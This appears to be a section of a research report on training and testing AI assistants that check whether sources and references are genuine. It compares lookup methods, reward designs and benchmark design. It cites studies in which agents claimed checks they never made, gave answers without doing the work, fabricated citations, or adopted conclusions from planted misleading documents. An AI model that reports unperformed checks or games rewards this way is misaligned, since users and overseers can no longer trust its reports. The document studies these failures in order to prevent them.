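Simpler methods may achieve much of what training is meant to do. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested several of them on real references and on references that were invented or contained errors. They gave GPT-5.1 a program that looks up references in databases, and varied who decided when to use it. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

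| Method | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 2% of references are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 may use the program | 98% | 47% | 4% |
| Program always runs, and GPT-5.1 sees the result | 84% | 14% | 11% |
| Program decides, and GPT-5.1 handles only unclear cases | 97% | 4% | 34% |

GPT-5.1 raised slightly more false alarms when it could choose when to look things up. Kim and colleagues explain that a model with optional lookups tends to flag a reference as soon as one database has no match, although every database lacks some real papers. They suggest flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or a record contradicts it.

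The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so the results probably overstate how well it works. On a second set of references, the false-alarm rate rose from 14% to about 26% when the program always ran, and from 4% to about 6% when it decided the clear cases. Both methods still did better than optional lookups, and neither required training.

A separate program can do the same for news sites. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), a program runs seven fixed searches about an outlet, and a language model turns the results into a short report. In early experiments, the fixed searches worked better than ones the model wrote itself. *MEDIAREF* (2026) provides a public collection of these reports, which cover things like an outlet's owners and fact-checking record. A newly invented outlet won't have an entry, so the assistant would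 still need to run the searches.

Instructing a model takes fewer resources than training it, but the effects of instructions vary widely. Omar and colleagues found that a short warning greatly reduced GPT-5's errors on invented medical terms. But in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of documents before rewriting its answers, and its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

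Instructions seem especially weak once an agent has accepted a claim. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that defensive prompts make agents check more but seldom make them correct what they already believe. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues planted documents that supported false conclusions. Models consistently recognised these documents as misleading when asked to verify them, but research agents still adopted some of the conclusions. Defences applied before and after the research helped only partly, so it makes sense to check a source when the agent first finds it.

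The news test by Pan and colleagues is weak evidence against filters in general. After a filter removed low-rated articles, Mistral scored 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing every fake should have made the questions easier. A low rating could also mean that an article was old or not very relevant, so the filter may have removed genuine articles too. A filter is safer when it matches something exact, such as the web address of a known hijacked journal.

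A developer should therefore start by making lookups compulsory. Training could then teach the assistant to interpret the results, for example to treat a missing record for a small new journal differently from a record that names another publisher.

### How training could go wrong

A model could learn what reputable sources look like instead of how to check them. According to *Attacks by Content* (2025), early programs for rating news sources relied on surface form rather than outside evidence. An agent that did the same would be easy to fool. Zhu and colleagues found that the apparent authority and style of a planted document affected how often agents adopted its conclusion.

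Some existing scores would encourage this if developers used them as rewards. *DREAM* (2026) gives government agencies and top universities 9 or 10 points and unverified blogs 1 to 3. An agent could gain points by replacing a specialist's careful blog post with a government page that says less. *AuthorityBench* (2026) measures a site's authority mainly by its links from other sites, which favours famous sites over obscure ones. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) instead uses professional ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, but calls them contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

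Training could also make a model reject genuine sources that it doesn't know. GPT-5.1 without lookups wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test by Kim and colleagues, and 76% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too new for its training data. The choice of reward can make this problem more or less likely. Suppose a model gains one point for rejecting a fake, loses one for rejecting a genuine source, and gets nothing for saying it couldn't confirm the source. It will score best by rejecting any source that is more than 50% likely to be fake. If it loses four points for rejecting a genuine source, it will score best by rejecting only sources that are more than 80% likely to be fake.

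If half the sources in training are fake, nearly every source that a good check flags will be fake, so a model would learn to reject whatever the check flags. Fakes are much rarer in real use, so many of the sources it rejected there would be genuine.

An assistant might also report checks it never made. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried to confirm an artwork's place on a website's list. The page it fetched contained only part of the introduction, but the agent wrote "I've got everything verified now" and added a gallery number it hadn't found there.

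*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares agents' answers with logs of their work on 97 tasks. Claude Opus and Sonnet reached answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs. In most of these runs, the agent gave a correct value that appeared in nothing it had run or read. Rewarding correct verdicts on sources would encourage the same behaviour, because a lucky guess that a journal is fake would be rewarded as much as a correct answer from looking it up.

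Training may already have taught some models to cite without checking. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found citations in 5.3% of outputs from the base version of OLMo-2, an open model, and in 76% after instruction training. Across all the models studied, 42.9% of the citations were labelled fabricated when looked up, and another 35.4% were labelled unverifiable.

### A fair test

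A fair test needs genuine and invented sources that look alike. Researchers could pair each invented university with a real one of similar size and age in the same country, and match their papers in style and subject. Otherwise a model could do well just by rejecting papers from small institutions. The researchers should keep the invented papers in a private collection to keep them out of real indexes, and let the assistant search real registries, which won't list the invented institutions.

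*The Synthetic Web* (2026) builds an artificial internet. It sets each site's credibility independently of how much the site publishes, so a model can't succeed by trusting the sites that publish the most. But it leaves out sites of medium credibility, because models had trouble telling them apart from the others. Many real journals are neither excellent nor fraudulent, so a fair test should include such cases.

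Developers should keep some types of fake out of training and use them only in the test. For example, they could train an assistant on invented universities and journals, then test it on hijacked journals and on papers that falsely name a real researcher. Good results would suggest that the assistant had learned to check sources, not just to recognise one kind of forgery. For references, the best types to hold back may be those with swapped authors and those with one or two words changed in the title, which were the hardest for almost every model Kim and colleagues tested.

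The results should show false rejections separately, by region, language and size of publisher. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gives a model an untrustworthy source that answers the question, and tests whether the model declines to use it. A fair test would also include obscure but honest sources that the model ought to use. "Couldn't confirm" should be a separate result, particularly when the assistant has searched the wrong database. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* handles court cases this way, because academic indexes don't cover them.

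The test also has to be large. If an assistant wrongly rejects 4% of 500 genuine sources, its actual rate of false rejections could be between about 2% and 6%. If 2% of sources are fake and the assistant catches 97% of them, the share of rejected sources that are fake could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

The trained assistant should be tested against the same model with an instruction, a filter and a compulsory lookup, all with access to the same databases. It should also be tested against a model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, since ordinary fine-tuning explained most of Llama's improvement in the news test.

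Finally, the researchers should check the logs to see which lookups the assistant made and whether its answer describes them correctly. Software can do much of this. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a test in which its detector caught 36 of 38 planted values that had no basis in the agent's work, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 values that did have a basis.

But a log can't show whether the lookup affected the answer, because an assistant could search a registry and ignore the result. To find out, the researchers could rerun the question with a different registry result, such as a valid record for an invented university or an error message for a real one. An assistant that relies on its lookups should change its verdict when it gets the valid record, and say it couldn't complete the check when it gets the error message.
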